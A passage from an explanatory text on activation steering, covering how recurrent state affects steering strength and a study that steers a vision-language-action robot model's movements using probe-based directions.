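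The running state could also change how strong the steering vector should be. If a recurrent layer retains 90% of its state from one token to the next, a vector that contributes 1 at every token builds up to nearly 10. The same strength could then be too weak at the start of a text and too strong later. Real models adjust how much they retain, so only steering experiments can show whether this matters.

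### Steering a robot's movements

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction and produces movements for a robot. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested steering in one such model, OpenVLA-OFT, on a simulated task of putting two mugs on two plates. A small nonlinear network, the action head, turns the model's last hidden states into the next eight movements. This network has no output vocabulary, so the researchers measured its output in millimetres.

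They first tested whether the hidden states could predict where a mug would end up after a given series of movements. The outcome depends on what the robot does, so a fixed probe for the mug's current position isn't enough. Their probe multiplies the hidden state by a summary of the movements. The summary includes their order, because turning and then driving forward leads to a different place from driving forward and then turning. This probe explained 95% and 96% of the variation in the two mugs' heights in new episodes, compared with 64% and 62% for the fixed probe.

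To steer, they calculated how a small change in the hidden state would alter the movements the action head produces, and combined this with the probe. This is the direction q = Jᵀβ used for the middle layers, except that J is computed through the action head instead of the remaining layers. They compared it with directions from the probes alone, using steps of equal length. The table gives the median difference in outcome, in millimetres, between steering forwards and backwards.

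| Quantity to increase | Through the action head | Movement probe alone | Position probe alone | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height of the gripper | +9.8 | +0.4 | −4.2 | +0.6 |
| Height of the white mug | +12.9 | +2.1 | −2.2 | −0.6 |
| Closeness of the white mug to its plate | +11.9 | +7.6 | −11.3 | −1.8 |
| Closeness of the gripper to the other mug | +9.3 | +1.7 | +2.9 | −0.4 |

Across all seven quantities, the direction through the action head raised the target steadily in 138 of 140 cases. The movement probe alone achieved at most three-quarters of that effect, and the position probe often moved the target the wrong way. The two probes failed because of their vectors, since a straight step in another direction from the same hidden state succeeded.

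The researchers calculated a new direction for every state, so this isn't evidence for one reusable direction. An increase over small enough steps is also expected, because any smooth function with a nonzero slope rises along its own gradient. It is more informative that the increase continued over steps large enough to move a mug by a centimetre, and that the direction closely matched one calculated from the simulator, with cosines of 0.98 or more.

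Their theory guarantees such an increase if a model chooses among possible movements with a softmax and steering adds α times each movement's outcome to its score. As α increases, the average outcome then rises at a rate equal to the variance of the outcome under the current probabilities. A variance is never negative, so the average can't fall, but it levels off as the probability of the most extreme movement approaches 1. In a toy example with 671 possible movements, the measured slopes matched this prediction. The action head of OpenVLA-OFT isn't a softmax, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it.

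When Jeong and colleagues recalculated the direction before each new series of movements, the effects accumulated. After 2.4 seconds, the gripper was 9 cm from the white mug when steered towards it, 11.8 cm without steering and 20 cm when steered away. Steering towards the other mug bent the path by a few centimetres, but the robot still went for the white mug first.
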